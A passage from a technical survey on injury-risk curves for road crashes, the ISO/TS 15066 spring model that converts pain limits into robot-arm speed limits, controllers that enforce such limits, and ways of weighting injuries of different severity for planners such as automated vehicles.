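*Speed and Speeding* (2026), from the European association of driving schools (EFA), still uses the old figures, giving a pedestrian a 20% chance of surviving an impact at 50 km/h. A database would have to miss about 43 of every 44 survivors, relative to deaths, to make an 8% risk of death look like 80%. The lower estimate does not justify driving faster in towns because, as Rosén and Sander point out, the risk of death at 50 km/h is still about five times the risk at 30 km/h.

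Weighted estimates are only as accurate as the national figures used to weight them, which usually come from the police. A pedestrian who is knocked down in a car park and walks home may not appear in any record. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) combines French data on all fatal crashes in 2011 with a one-in-twenty sample of other injury crashes, and weights the result to account for mild injuries that the police missed. Monfort and Mueller weighted their sample to match police-reported crashes, so their curve probably still overstates the risk at low speeds.

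Some databases also leave out uninjured people on purpose. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits its curves to GIDAS crashes, all of which caused at least a slight injury. These curves give the chance that an injury will be severe or fatal once somebody has been hurt. A planner needs the chance of a severe injury given a collision, which is lower because some collisions hurt nobody.

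Leaving out harmless crashes can make a curve too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. In *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, Lübbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024) added estimated numbers of non-injury crashes to the German records and refitted the curves for car occupants. The risk of a MAIS3+ injury in a side impact on the occupant's own side then reached 10% at roughly 70 km/h, compared with 140 km/h without the added crashes.

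The likely explanation is that most of the missing crashes were slow. Without them, the fitted curve starts too high at low speeds and then climbs too gradually, so it can reach 10% risk at far too high a speed. In the ten-to-one example, the slope stayed correct because only the outcome determined which crashes were missing. When speed also affects which crashes are recorded, a single weight for each outcome cannot correct the curve. This error is dangerous because a speed limit based on the uncorrected curve would be twice as high as one based on the corrected curve.

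### Speeds that nobody measured

Most crash records do not contain a measured speed. Wang relied on a computer program that reconstructs delta-v from evidence such as vehicle damage. Some cars had recorders that stored delta-v directly, but Wang did not use these readings, to avoid mixing two kinds of measurement.

The records that Wang started from represented 15.9 million occupants, but only 5.5 million had both a usable injury score and a delta-v. The database did not score injuries in vehicles more than ten years old, and the reconstruction program could not handle many rollovers, sideswipes and collisions with large trucks. Wang warns that the missing cases are not random. If old cars protect people less well, the curves will underestimate the risk of injury in them. The curves may also overestimate the risk in minor crashes, since the database includes only crashes that left at least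 one vehicle needing a tow.

Where investigators do estimate a speed, the estimate contains some error. In about 85% of pedestrian cases in GIDAS, they calculate the speed from the car's braking distance after the impact, *d*, and its estimated deceleration, *A*, using the formula *v* = √(2*Ad*). For example, a car that brakes to a stop over 20 metres at 7 metres per second squared was travelling at about 60 km/h. Rosén and Sander calculate that typical errors of 10% in both inputs produce a 7% error in the speed, and errors of 20% produce a 14% error.

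If the errors in recorded speed all go in one direction, the whole curve shifts. Random errors flatten the curve, because each point mixes slower and faster impacts. For example, some of the crashes recorded at 80 km/h really happened at 70 km/h and others at 90 km/h.

Rosén and Sander estimated the size of this effect by adding random errors of increasing size to the recorded speeds and refitting the curve each time to see how *a* and *b* changed. They then extended the trend backwards to estimate the values they would have found with no error. They concluded that their curve holds up to 50 km/h and gives risks that are slightly too low above that. This result depends on the size of the original errors, which they estimated mainly from their own experience of reconstructing crashes. Biased sampling matters more to a planner of city streets, because it changed the estimated risk at 50 km/h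 by a factor of four or more.

### What an average curve hides

A single injury-risk curve for all pedestrians averages over people whose risks differ widely. Monfort and Mueller publish a formula that includes the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's *hood leading edge*, where its front meets its bonnet. For an average vehicle at 40 km/h, their formula gives a 30-year-old a 25% risk of a MAIS3+F injury and a 70-year-old a 52% risk. To keep the risk to 10%, a car could go no faster than 28 km/h near the 30-year-old and 15 km/h near the 70-year-old. The average curve gives a limit of 24 km/h, which would be too fast near the 70-year-old.

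These figures are rough, though there is little doubt that the odds of serious injury rise with age. In the formula, being 40 years older multiplies those odds by about 3.2, but the confidence interval for the effect of a single year, compounded over 40 years, allows anything from about 1.5 to 10.

Age also affects injury risk for car occupants. Dean, Lübbe and colleagues found that in head-on crashes, occupants aged 65 or over had a 50% risk of a moderate or worse injury at a delta-v of 40 km/h, while younger occupants reached the same risk at 65 km/h. The uncertainty is again large, at plus or minus 21 percentage points for the older group and 33 for the younger.

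Monfort and Mueller found no clear difference between male and female pedestrians in the risk of serious injury or death. This is weak evidence that there is none, because a sample of 202 crashes could easily miss an important difference. Their best estimate is that men's odds of serious injury are 0.89 times women's, but the data are compatible with any ratio from 0.34 to 2.28. For death, the range is wider, from 0.30 to 6.42.

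Comparisons between men and women inside vehicles can also be misleading because the two groups may not travel in the same vehicles or have the same kinds of crash. Dean and colleagues estimated that in side impacts, occupants of passenger cars reach a 50% risk of moderate or worse injury at a delta-v of about 30 km/h, and occupants of light trucks and vans at about 44 km/h, though the margins of error are too wide to establish the exact gap. If the women in a database more often rode in small cars and the men in pickups, a raw comparison would count part of the vehicles' effect as a difference between men's and women's bodies.

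Adjusting for the type of vehicle removes its effect on the injury figure, but also changes what the figure measures. A seatbelt designer can use the adjusted figure to see whether women's bodies are injured more easily in the same crash. The raw figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know which people are getting hurt on the roads. Neither figure determines whether a planner may treat people differently by age or sex.

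The type of vehicle also affects pedestrians' risk of injury, and the evidence for this is stronger. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, the median hood leading edge was 75 cm high on cars and 109 cm on pickup trucks. At 24 km/h, the risk of a MAIS3+F injury is almost the same, 9% for cars and 11% for pickups. At 56 km/h, it is 52% for cars and 91% for pickups. A tall front hits the torso instead of the legs, and tends to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path rather than up onto the hood.

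Vehicle height also seems to explain most of the disagreement between countries. The American curves reach the same injury risk at speeds 20% to 40% lower than the German curves of Lübbe and colleagues. When Monfort and Mueller drew a separate curve for a car of median height, it came close to the German one, which was based on a sample of 87% passenger cars.

A planner can account for this difference without any information about the pedestrian, because its designers know the vehicle's shape. The average American curve would underestimate the harm an automated pickup could do at 56 km/h, and a German curve would underestimate it further. Designers can't use these data to make the same correction for children, because Rosén and Sander excluded everyone under 15 and Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16. Monfort and Mueller did so because a bonnet that reaches an adult's hip may strike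 a child much higher on the body.

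## Turning contact data into speed and energy limits

An injury risk curve for a car has speed on one axis, so an engineer can read a speed limit directly from it. The pain data for robots are forces and pressures, but a controller can only set how fast the arm is moving when a collision starts. ISO/TS 15066 therefore uses a simple collision model to convert each permitted force into a permitted speed.

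### Two masses and a spring

The model treats the robot as a block with effective mass *m*_R and the body part as a block with mass *m*_H. The soft tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness *k*, the force in newtons per metre of compression. The body part starts at rest and the robot approaches at speed *v*. If the person is also moving, *v* is the closing speed.

When the robot touches the skin, the spring starts to compress. It slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The force peaks when both blocks are moving at the same speed, *v*\*, because the spring then stops getting shorter. Momentum is conserved, as in a car crash, so:

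*v*\* = *m*_R*v* / (*m*_R + *m*_H)

At that moment, the blocks have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is:

½*m*_R*v*² − ½(*m*_R + *m*_H)*v*\*² = ½*μv*²

Here *μ* = *m*_R*m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H), which physicists call the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is in the spring, and a spring pushing with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal gives a peak force of *F* = *v*√(*kμ*). If the permitted force is *F*_max, the highest permitted speed is:

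*v*_max = *F*_max / √(*kμ*) = (*F*_max / √*k*) × √(1/*m*_R + 1/*m*_H)

Engineers can also write the limit as an energy. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) gives the maximum energy a collision may transfer to the tissue as *F*_max²/(2*k*). It also explains that ISO/TS 15066 assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the blocks do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the limit does not need this assumption, because the force peaks before the blocks either separate or stay together.

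The permitted speed depends mostly on the lighter of the two masses. It is never less than *F*_max divided by the square root of *k* times the lighter mass, and never more than 1.41 times that figure, which it reaches when the masses are equal. (Zanella and colleagues mistakenly give the lower figure as an upper bound.)

### A worker's hand, free or trapped

The KUKA LBR iiwa, an arm designed to work beside people, has about 20 kg of moving parts. ISO/TS 15066 lets designers use half of that, 10 kg, as the arm's effective mass when the gripper is empty. The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. For the back of the non-dominant hand, it permits 140 N in a lasting contact and 280 N in the first half-second.

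If the hand is free to move, the reduced mass is 0.57 kg and √(*kμ*) is 206. The peak force rises by 206 N for each metre per second of arm speed and reaches 280 N at 1.36 metres per second.

A hand caught between the gripper and the bench cannot move away. In the model, this gives the hand an infinite mass, so 1/*m*_H becomes zero and the reduced mass is the robot's full 10 kg. Each metre per second now adds 866 N, so the force reaches 140 N at only 0.16 metres per second.

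The speed limit for a free hand is more than eight times the limit for a trapped hand. The higher permitted force accounts for a factor of 2, and the hand's ability to move away accounts for a factor of 4.2. The table shows the two effects separately, with speeds in metres per second.

| | 280 N permitted | 140 N permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hand free to move | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| Hand trapped | 0.32 | 0.16 |

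The choice between these speeds depends on how the designer classifies the contact. Certifico, an Italian publisher on safety and compliance, reproduces the definitions from ISO/TS 15066. A *transient* contact leaves the body part free to recoil, while in a *quasi-static* contact the robot can clamp it against something else. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the permitted force for quasi-static contact but does not change the hand's mass in the formula. A designer who follows it literally would let the arm approach a trapped hand at 0.68 metres per second, which by the same model would produce a peak force of 588 N, more than four times the limit. They recommend treating the trapped hand as immovable, which gives a speed of 0.16 metres per second.

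Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, also treat the trapped hand as immovable but calculate separate speeds for forces of 280 N and 140 N. On their reading, the first peak may reach 280 N even if the hand is trapped, provided that the force falls below 140 N within half a second. That would allow 0.32 metres per second. A designer who cannot be sure that the arm will release the hand in time should use 0.16 metres per second, the speed for 140 N.

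Less evidence supports doubling the pain limits for short contacts than supports the limits themselves, because the Mainz volunteers experienced only slow pressure. ISO/TS 15066 applies the factor of two everywhere except the skull, forehead and face. Zanella and colleagues cite two older studies, from 1995 and 2003, in support of it. The Fraunhofer team later proposed ratios from 1.1 to 2.8, so a uniform factor of two is a simplification that sets the limit too high wherever the true ratio is lower.

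The free-hand speed is also safe only if nothing hard is behind the hand. At 1.36 metres per second, the robot arm carries 9.2 J of kinetic energy, and the tissue absorbs 0.52 J of it at the peak of the contact. Most of the rest stays in the arm, which is still moving at 1.28 metres per second and pushing the hand ahead of it. If the hand then meets a wall or a fixture, the model gives a force of more than 1,000 N.

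Braking after contact is unlikely to reduce the first peak in force. In the model, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after the robot touches it. One of the stricter safety presets on the UR10e, another arm that Svarny and colleagues tested, allows 300 milliseconds for stopping. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

### Contact area and body part

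All these speeds assume a blunt contact. The pressure limit permits less force over a smaller area, so the trapped-hand speed falls from 0.16 to 0.11 metres per second for a contact of 0.5 square centimetres, and to about 0.02 for a corner touching 0.1 square centimetres.

Rounding the corner spreads the pressure over a larger area, but the force must still stay within its own limit. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² lets the robot move twice as fast. On the back of the hand, that would permit 380 N, well above the force limit, so the larger area would not justify a higher speed.

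Because the permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, any percentage error in the pain data produces the same percentage error in the speed. For a contact of half a square centimetre on a trapped palm, replacing the specification's pressure limit with Behrens and Pliske's figure would lower the permitted speed from 0.15 to 0.04 metres per second. The speed also depends on the share of people to be protected. If designers used the force at which one person in ten reports pain from a blow to the back of the hand, 108 N in the Fraunhofer model, the permitted speed for a free hand would drop from 1.36 to 0.52 metres per second.

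Tissue stiffness has a weaker effect, since speed varies with its square root, but designers who update the force limits also need to update the stiffness values. Fraunhofer IFF warns that combining new force limits with old stiffness values would produce wrong results in robot tests and could seriously endanger people who work with the robots. It ran a follow-up study to derive stiffness values from the same volunteers as its force limits.

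Speed limits for other parts of the body are very different. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values for the face (65 N, 75 N/mm and 4.4 kg) and the lower leg (130 N, 60 N/mm and 75 kg). With the 10 kg arm, these values give limits of 0.14 metres per second for the face and 0.36 for the leg, with the leg's force doubled for a short contact. The leg tolerates nearly as much force as the hand, but its speed limit is far lower because the specification assigns it the mass of the whole body, on the grounds that a standing person cannot pull a leg away from a blow.

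### How heavy a moving arm is

The rule that effective mass is half the moving mass plus the payload does not account for the arm's posture or the point of contact. For a uniform 12 kg rod hinged at one end and swinging horizontally, the effective mass is 4 kg at the tip and 16 kg at the midpoint, but the rule gives 6 kg at both. For a trapped hand with a limit of 140 N, the rule would therefore allow 0.21 metres per second at either point. That is too strict at the tip, where the model gives 0.26, and too lenient at the midpoint, where it gives 0.13.

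For a real arm, engineers calculate the effective mass *m*_u in a direction *u* from a formula due to the roboticist Oussama Khatib:

1/*m*_u = *u*ᵀ *J* *M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ *u*

*M* describes the inertia of the arm's joints in their current position, and *J* converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The right-hand side is the acceleration that a push of one newton in direction *u* would give that point. Dividing the force of the push by this acceleration gives a mass.

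A better estimate of the arm's effective mass helps more when the hand is trapped than when it is free. If that mass were 5 kg instead of 10 in the hand example, the trapped-hand speed limit would rise by 41%, from 0.16 to 0.23 metres per second. The free-hand limit would rise by only 3%, because it depends mostly on the hand's small mass.

Some arms can hold the gripper in the same place with the elbow in several positions, so their controllers can choose the posture that presents the least mass in the direction of a likely collision. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a proposal to average the mass over all possible directions when the collision direction is unknown. The average is better for comparing postures than for setting a safety limit, because the arm may hit someone in a direction in which its mass is above the average.

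### Checking the formula against collisions

Svarny and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a device that imitates the back of a hand. They tested the arms with and without a commercial soft skin, which contains air and signals the robot to stop when something presses on it.

In some set-ups, an arm could move at up to four times the speed that the formula permits and still stay within the force limits. Padding explains part of the difference. Svarny and colleagues extend the formula by adding the energy that a pad absorbs before it is flat:

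*v*_max = √(*F*_max²/(*kμ*) + *d*²*k*_s/*μ*)

Here *d* is how far the pad can compress and *k*_s is its stiffness. The pad compresses by 16 mm with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m, so it absorbs 0.38 J, whereas a trapped hand may absorb only 0.13 J at 140 N. Adding the pad doubles the KUKA arm's speed limit for a trapped hand, from 0.16 to 0.32 m/s.

The formula can also be too lenient, because it covers the energy the arm brings into the collision but not the energy its motors add afterwards. When Svarny and colleagues turned off every automatic stop on the KUKA arm, the force in clamped contacts exceeded 500 N even at low speeds. At 0.2 metres per second, the slowest speed they tried, the formula predicts 173 N. On the UR10e, they inferred the effective mass from the measured force and got as much as 60 kg, compared with 12.5 kg from Khatib's formula. They suggest that both the arm's mass and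 the controller's reaction to a collision matter.

In clamped contacts on the UR10e, the skin lowered peak forces on average by 10% when it triggered an ordinary protective stop and by 56% when it triggered an emergency stop. After an emergency stop, the arm kept pressing on the device instead of bouncing back, though with less than 140 N.

A speed from the formula is thus a reasonable starting point for a design, but it cannot replace a measurement on the finished installation.

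### What the 2025 standard made binding

ISO (2025) moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations, and avoided the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. The formula supports this change because the payload, the contact area and the surfaces that could trap a hand all depend on the installation. The same arm may therefore be safe at one bench and dangerous at another.

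ISO standards contain *normative* text, which a firm must follow to claim compliance, and *informative* text, which offers guidance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the earlier documents and shows how it divides the material on contact between the two.

| Subject | Normative | Informative |
|---|---|---|
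| Limits on contact | Limit force and pressure wherever the design relies on contact being harmless | The values for each point on the body (Annex M) |
| Measurement | Measure the forces and pressures that contact produces | The measuring procedure (Annex N) |
| Documentation | State the limits, contact areas and effective masses in the handbook | |
| Keeping a distance | Calculate the separation between robot and person by a set formula (Annex L) | |

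A firm must therefore limit and measure contact forces, but the figure of 140 N for the back of the hand remains guidance. Hartmann and colleagues still regard Annex M as an essential reference because the binding text refers to it. Leaving the values out of the binding text seems sensible while researchers disagree about them so widely. In principle, a firm could adopt the lower pressure limits from the later trials without waiting for a new edition. But two firms could also apply different limits to the same task and both claim to comply.

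Hartmann and colleagues expect that the measurements will make robots take longer to commission and raise engineering costs, even for simple installations. They suggest that simulations could find the points where contact is likely to exceed a limit, so that engineers need fewer physical tests.

Even the normative clauses are not law in themselves. *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak standards office's edition, describes the standard as "one voluntary means" of meeting the European Union's safety requirements for machinery. Once the Union cites the standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the normative clauses is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A manufacturer may also show compliance another way.

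### Reading a speed from injury data

In *On making robots understand safety* (2012), Haddadin and colleagues started from injury instead of pain and did not use the spring model. They dropped weights of different masses and shapes onto pig tissue and graded the damage in medical terms. For a given shape and body part, the results give a curve of the highest speed at which each mass stays below a chosen level of injury.

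Their *motion supervisor* is software that applies these curves while the arm is working. It checks a set of points on the arm that might hit someone. At each point, it calculates the effective mass in the direction of travel and looks up the permitted speed for that mass and the shape there. If the arm would exceed the permitted speed at any point, the supervisor slows the whole motion until every point is within its limit.

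The pig-foot tests by Kirschner and colleagues show how much the shape can matter. For an effective mass of 2 kg, the energies at which they first saw cuts or abrasions correspond to speeds of 1.6 metres per second for the wedge, 1.05 for the metal sheet and 0.9 for the edge. Injury starts at these speeds, so a supervisor would need a margin below them. Software given only the arm's mass would have to treat every part of the arm as an edge, or allow speeds at which an edge can cut.

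Injury data also remove the need to assume how the speed limit depends on the arm's effective mass. Under a fixed energy limit, halving that mass always raises the permitted speed by 41%. In the spring model, the same change hardly affects the limit for a free hand. Tests with several masses can show which pattern real tissue follows, and the supervisor can use the measured curve whatever its shape.

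The main weakness of this method is that it needs a lot of data. The ISO formula gives a speed for any arm once a designer has a force, a stiffness and two masses, but the supervisor has no curve for a screwdriver against a cheek until somebody has tested something similar. The two methods also protect people from different harms, so a supervisor set to prevent cuts may permit a blunt blow that hurts a great deal. A designer with both kinds of data could calculate both speeds and use the lower one.

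### Keeping the arm within the limit

The simplest way to enforce a limit is *speed scaling*, in which the arm follows its planned path more slowly. Suppose the gripper travels half a metre to the bench. This takes 0.37 seconds at the free-hand speed and 3.1 seconds at the trapped-hand speed, ignoring the time needed to speed up and brake. If the gripper can trap a hand only in the last 5 cm above the bench, slowing down just for that stretch takes 0.64 seconds in total.

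Scaling can also depend on where people are. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when people are far away. One remedy is to let the robot move fast while it can still stop before reaching anyone, and apply the contact limits only when a person comes closer. This requires sensors that detect people reliably.

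An *energy tank* limits energy instead of speed. The controller starts with a fixed number of joules and subtracts the energy its commands put into the arm. When none are left, the software blocks any command that would add more energy. If the starting amount is too low, the arm may stop before it finishes the task. If it is too high, the limit never takes effect, and Zanella and colleagues warn that a controller can then be provably stable and still release a dangerous burst of energy.

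How designers calculate the balance also affects productivity. According to Zanella and colleagues, the framework in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* limits the arm's total kinetic energy to what the tissue may absorb. This is correct for a trapped hand, but if the hand is free, the tissue receives only a small part of that energy. For the 10 kg arm and a force of 280 N, the rule permits 0.32 metres per second instead of 1.36, which is about three-quarters slower. The framework recovers some speed elsewhere by adjusting the energy limit to the nearest body part.

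A *control barrier function* restricts how quickly the arm may approach its limit. Let *h* be the energy limit minus the arm's current kinetic energy. The controller must satisfy:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The constant *α* sets how fast the margin may shrink. With an energy limit of 0.52 J and *α* = 10 per second, an arm that already has 0.42 J may gain energy at no more than 1 J per second. At the limit, it may not gain any. At each step, the software picks the permitted command closest to the planned one, so it barely interferes while the arm is well below its limit. The software needs an accurate model of the arm's inertia, and an unfamiliar payload can make that model wrong.

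Because these methods can all enforce the same limit, the loss of productivity depends mainly on how cautious the limit has to be. Zanella and colleagues estimated the loss by simulating a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, in postures throughout its workspace. Their baseline assumes that the body part the robot might hit is known, that nothing can trap that part, and that the software calculates the effective mass for each posture and direction. The table shows how much of the baseline speed remains under more cautious assumptions.

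| Assumption | Hand | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effective mass from the ISO rule | 90% | 57% | 70% |
| Clamping always possible | 26% | 49% | 85% |
| Both of the above | 14% | 27% | 47% |
| Both, and the body part unknown | 5% | 6% | 46% |

If it isn't known which body part the arm might hit, the arm has to move everywhere at the speed allowed for the face, about 0.1 metres per second. The table shows how much speed is lost. An arm that spends most of its cycle waiting for a worker or closing its gripper would lose a much smaller share of its production.

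Zanella and colleagues note that most factories still use fixed, cautious limits, partly because systems that track people are not yet reliable enough and smaller firms prefer simpler equipment. For a task that puts only the worker's hands at risk, rearranging the bench so that nothing can trap a hand may be a cheaper improvement. This raises the robot's speed from 14% of the baseline to 90%, even with the crude ISO rule for the arm's effective mass. Calculating that mass more accurately, without rearranging the bench, raises the speed to 26%.

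## Putting injuries of different severity on one scale

A car that includes harm in its planner's cost function has to compare injuries of different severity. One path may carry a small chance of a fractured skull and another a larger chance of a bruised arm. To choose between them, the planner needs *severity weights*, numbers that state how bad each injury is relative to the others. The designer of a speed limit for a robot arm doesn't need these weights, because the limit guards against only one level of harm.

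### Why AIS scores do not add up

The AIS gives every injury a score, but the scores only rank injuries by severity, so they can't be used directly as weights. An injury that scores 3 is worse than one that scores 1, but not necessarily three times as bad.

US transport guidance makes the gap much wider. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, value an AIS 3 injury at 0.105 of a death and an AIS 1 injury at 0.003, a ratio of 35. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AIS 3 injury, and another gives a 1 in 100 chance of an AIS 1 injury. A planner that multiplied raw AIS scores by probabilities would get 0.003 for the first path and 0.01 for the second, so it would choose the first. With the guidance's fractions, the expected harm is 0.000105 of a death on the first path and 0.00003 on the second, so the planner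 would have chosen the path with three and a half times the expected harm.

Adding severity scores also fails when one person has several injuries. In *The Injury Severity Score*, Baker, O'Neill and colleagues studied 2,128 people whom road crashes killed or sent to one of eight Baltimore hospitals in 1968 and 1969. The death rate was 24% among people whose two worst-injured body regions scored 4 and 3, and 22% among those with a single region scoring 5, although the totals are 7 and 5. People with scores of 5 and 2 had a quite different death rate from those with 4 and 3, even though both pairs add up to 7.

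Squaring the scores before adding them worked better, since 4² + 3² and 5² both equal 25. The resulting *Injury Severity Score* is the sum of the squares of the highest AIS score in each of the three worst-injured body regions. It accounted for 49% of the variation in mortality, compared with 25% for the highest AIS score alone. AAAM counts a total above 15 as serious injury.

A planner could use this score to predict deaths, but it is a poor general weight. Baker and colleagues fitted it only to deaths, so it does not reflect how well survivors recover. A weight based on MAIS would be the same for people with very different risks of death. In Baker and colleagues' data, among people whose worst injury scored 4, the death rate was 6% if they had at most a minor injury elsewhere and 60% if they had a second injury scoring 4.

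### A price derived from small risks

The US guidance measures injuries against the *value of a statistical life*, which is what people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they pay a total of $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

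Trottenberg and Rivkin's figure, $9.1 million in 2012, is the average from nine studies of the extra pay employers must offer for dangerous jobs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, raises it to $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, to reflect higher prices and incomes. The uncertainty is large, so the department asks analysts to repeat their calculations with values 40% lower and 40% higher.

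The department applies the same value to everyone, regardless of age or income. This is partly a policy decision, and other agencies have decided differently. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, and in February 2026 it went back to a single value, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Wage studies could not have settled whether children should have a higher value, because they cover working adults.

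The calculation assumes that people would pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk. The official figure gives $14.20 for a risk of 1 in a million, which most people could pay, but $7.1 million for a 50% risk, which very few could. Trottenberg and Rivkin acknowledge that this assumption stops holding once the payment takes a substantial part of someone's income.

Goodall warns against reading the figure as the price of a particular person's life, and this warning matters most when death is likely. People do not use the figure to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. It suits ordinary driving, where each manoeuvre adds a minute risk, but not the last second before a crash, when the chance of killing someone may be 30%.

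The dollar value matters only when a planner weighs injury against time or money. When it compares one injury with another, the dollar value multiplies both sides and cancels out, so an emergency planner that ignores delay and comfort needs only the fractions.

### Where the fractions come from

The fractions for each grade of injury come from *quality-adjusted life years*, in which a year of perfect health counts as 1 and death as 0, because wage studies do not show what people would pay to avoid each grade. Physicians estimated how much each injury would impair a person's thinking, movement, grip, senses and appearance, how much pain it would cause, and how long these effects would last. Researchers converted these ratings into healthy years lost, and expressed the result as a share of the years lost in a death.

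Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) revised the fractions for NHTSA in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*. The physicians' ratings were 40 years old by then. For people admitted to hospital, they adjusted the ratings to match how patients had actually recovered in studies in five countries. The weight of a MAIS 3 injury rose by almost three-quarters.

| Severity | 2013 guidance | Ratio to MAIS 1 | Value at $14.2 million per death | Blincoe and colleagues |
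|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1 | 0.003 | 1 | $43,000 | 0.004 |
| MAIS 2 | 0.047 | 16 | $667,000 | 0.042 |
| MAIS 3 | 0.105 | 35 | $1.49 million | 0.183 |
| MAIS 4 | 0.266 | 89 | $3.78 million | 0.304 |
| MAIS 5 | 0.593 | 198 | $8.42 million | 0.525 |

Both sets remain in use. The *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the agency that regulates trucks and buses (FMCSA), keeps the older fractions. A planner would count nearly ten MAIS 3 injuries as equal to a death if it used the FMCSA figures, and between five and six if it used the NHTSA figures.

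Some of the numbers also depend on decisions that patient data cannot settle. In a few cases, the calculation by Blincoe and colleagues rated an injury as a greater loss than death. They accepted that some people might fear severe, lasting pain and impairment more than dying, but they did not trust the method to support that judgement, so they capped the loss at a whole remaining life. Another decision is whether to value a healthy year in the future less than one now. The MAIS 4 weight is 0.228 if both count equally, and 0.304 if future years are discounted by 3% annually.

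### Other ways to compare injuries

*A Search for Priorities in Crash Protection* (Malliaris, Hitchcock and Hedlund, 1982) proposed a measure called *Harm*. It multiplies the number of injuries or injured people, including deaths, by the cost of each, then adds up the results.

In *Derivation of a Harm Metric to Assess Total Occupant Injury*, Gildfind and Rees used Harm as a planner would, as a single number for a computer to minimise. Working with the Australian carmaker Holden, they looked for the deceleration pattern that would least injure the people inside a crashing car. In a simulated crash at 56 km/h, the best pattern cut Harm from A$82,343 to A$23,286. The optimisation allowed the force on the thigh to rise slightly, from 1,878 to 1,938 N, because much larger gains for the head and chest outweighed it.

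Gildfind and Rees's costs differ by body region as well as by AIS score. An AIS 5 head injury cost A$328,200 and an AIS 5 chest injury A$54,700. They do not believe the dollar totals, which rest on incomplete data, but argue that the method can still weigh injuries sensibly against each other. This is a fair defence for a designer comparing crash patterns, but it would not help a planner that has to weigh Harm against a passenger's time, because that comparison depends on the totals.

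Harm also depends heavily on which costs are included. Blincoe and colleagues put medical care at $69,345 for a survivor with a MAIS 3 injury and $17,289 for a person who dies, because people who die need less treatment. If the weights were based on medical bills alone, a death would count as about a quarter of a serious injury. Including lost earnings ranks death above serious injury, but it also gives an injured pensioner less weight than an engineer with the same injury.

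*Disability weights* rate the severity of health conditions without putting a price on them. Researchers describe two people's health to members of the public and ask which of them is healthier. The more people agree, the farther apart the two conditions lie on the scale. Further questions fix the ends of the scale at 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* puts mild hearing loss at 0.011 and an untreated spinal cord injury below the neck at 0.648. Most of its weights fall within the margins of error of those from the Global Burden of Disease project, which compares illness and injury worldwide.

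Patients often rate the severity of injuries differently from the public. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* gives a broken hip a weight of 0.273 a year after the injury, while the Global Burden of Disease weight, which is based on the public's answers, is 0.058. Over ten years, those weights amount to 2.7 and 0.6 lost years of healthy life. The patients' weights were higher for 22 of 26 kinds of injury, but lower for severe brain injury and for spinal cord injury at the neck. All the patients had been admitted to hospital, so their injuries may have been worse than the ones the public had in mind. Even so, a nearly fivefold gap for such a common injury is a reason to check any planner's weights against patients' experience.

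Disability weights also vary with how the injury is defined. *Review of disability weight studies* found weights for paraplegia from 0.047 to 0.725. Much of that range reflects whether the paraplegia is treated, since a single study gave 0.047 with treatment and 0.440 without.

Measures of permanent impairment cover only what remains after recovery. The Functional Capacity Index, for example, predicts how much a person will still be unable to do a year after an injury. These measures can rank injuries in the opposite order from AIS, which is based largely on the threat to life. They can rate a crushed ankle, which seldom kills but may never heal properly, as worse than a ruptured spleen, which can kill within hours but leave a survivor almost unimpaired. Impairment measures need a separate entry for death, and they omit pain that fades within the year.

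Safety standards often use broad severity classes. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety systems in road vehicles, has four, from S0 for no injury to S3 for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may well not survive. Developers combine the class with how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily someone could control it to determine how strict their development process must be. The standard doesn't assign weights to the classes, but its rules imply a rough factor of ten between them, because moving up a severity class generally tightens the requirements as much as moving up a frequency class, and the higher frequency classes are about a factor of ten apart. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built is coarser still, with a single boundary at MAIS 3.

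*Strict priority* for the worst injuries is meant to avoid using ratios. The planner compares paths by their chance of causing a death and considers lesser injuries only to break a tie. But two paths almost never have exactly the same chance of killing someone, so a planner that followed the rule exactly would break one person's leg for certain to reduce another's risk of death by one in a billion. Designers can make the planner ignore differences below a threshold, but that threshold sets how much extra risk of death the car may accept to prevent a broken leg, which is the kind of trade-off they wanted to avoid.

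### Four crashes in three orders

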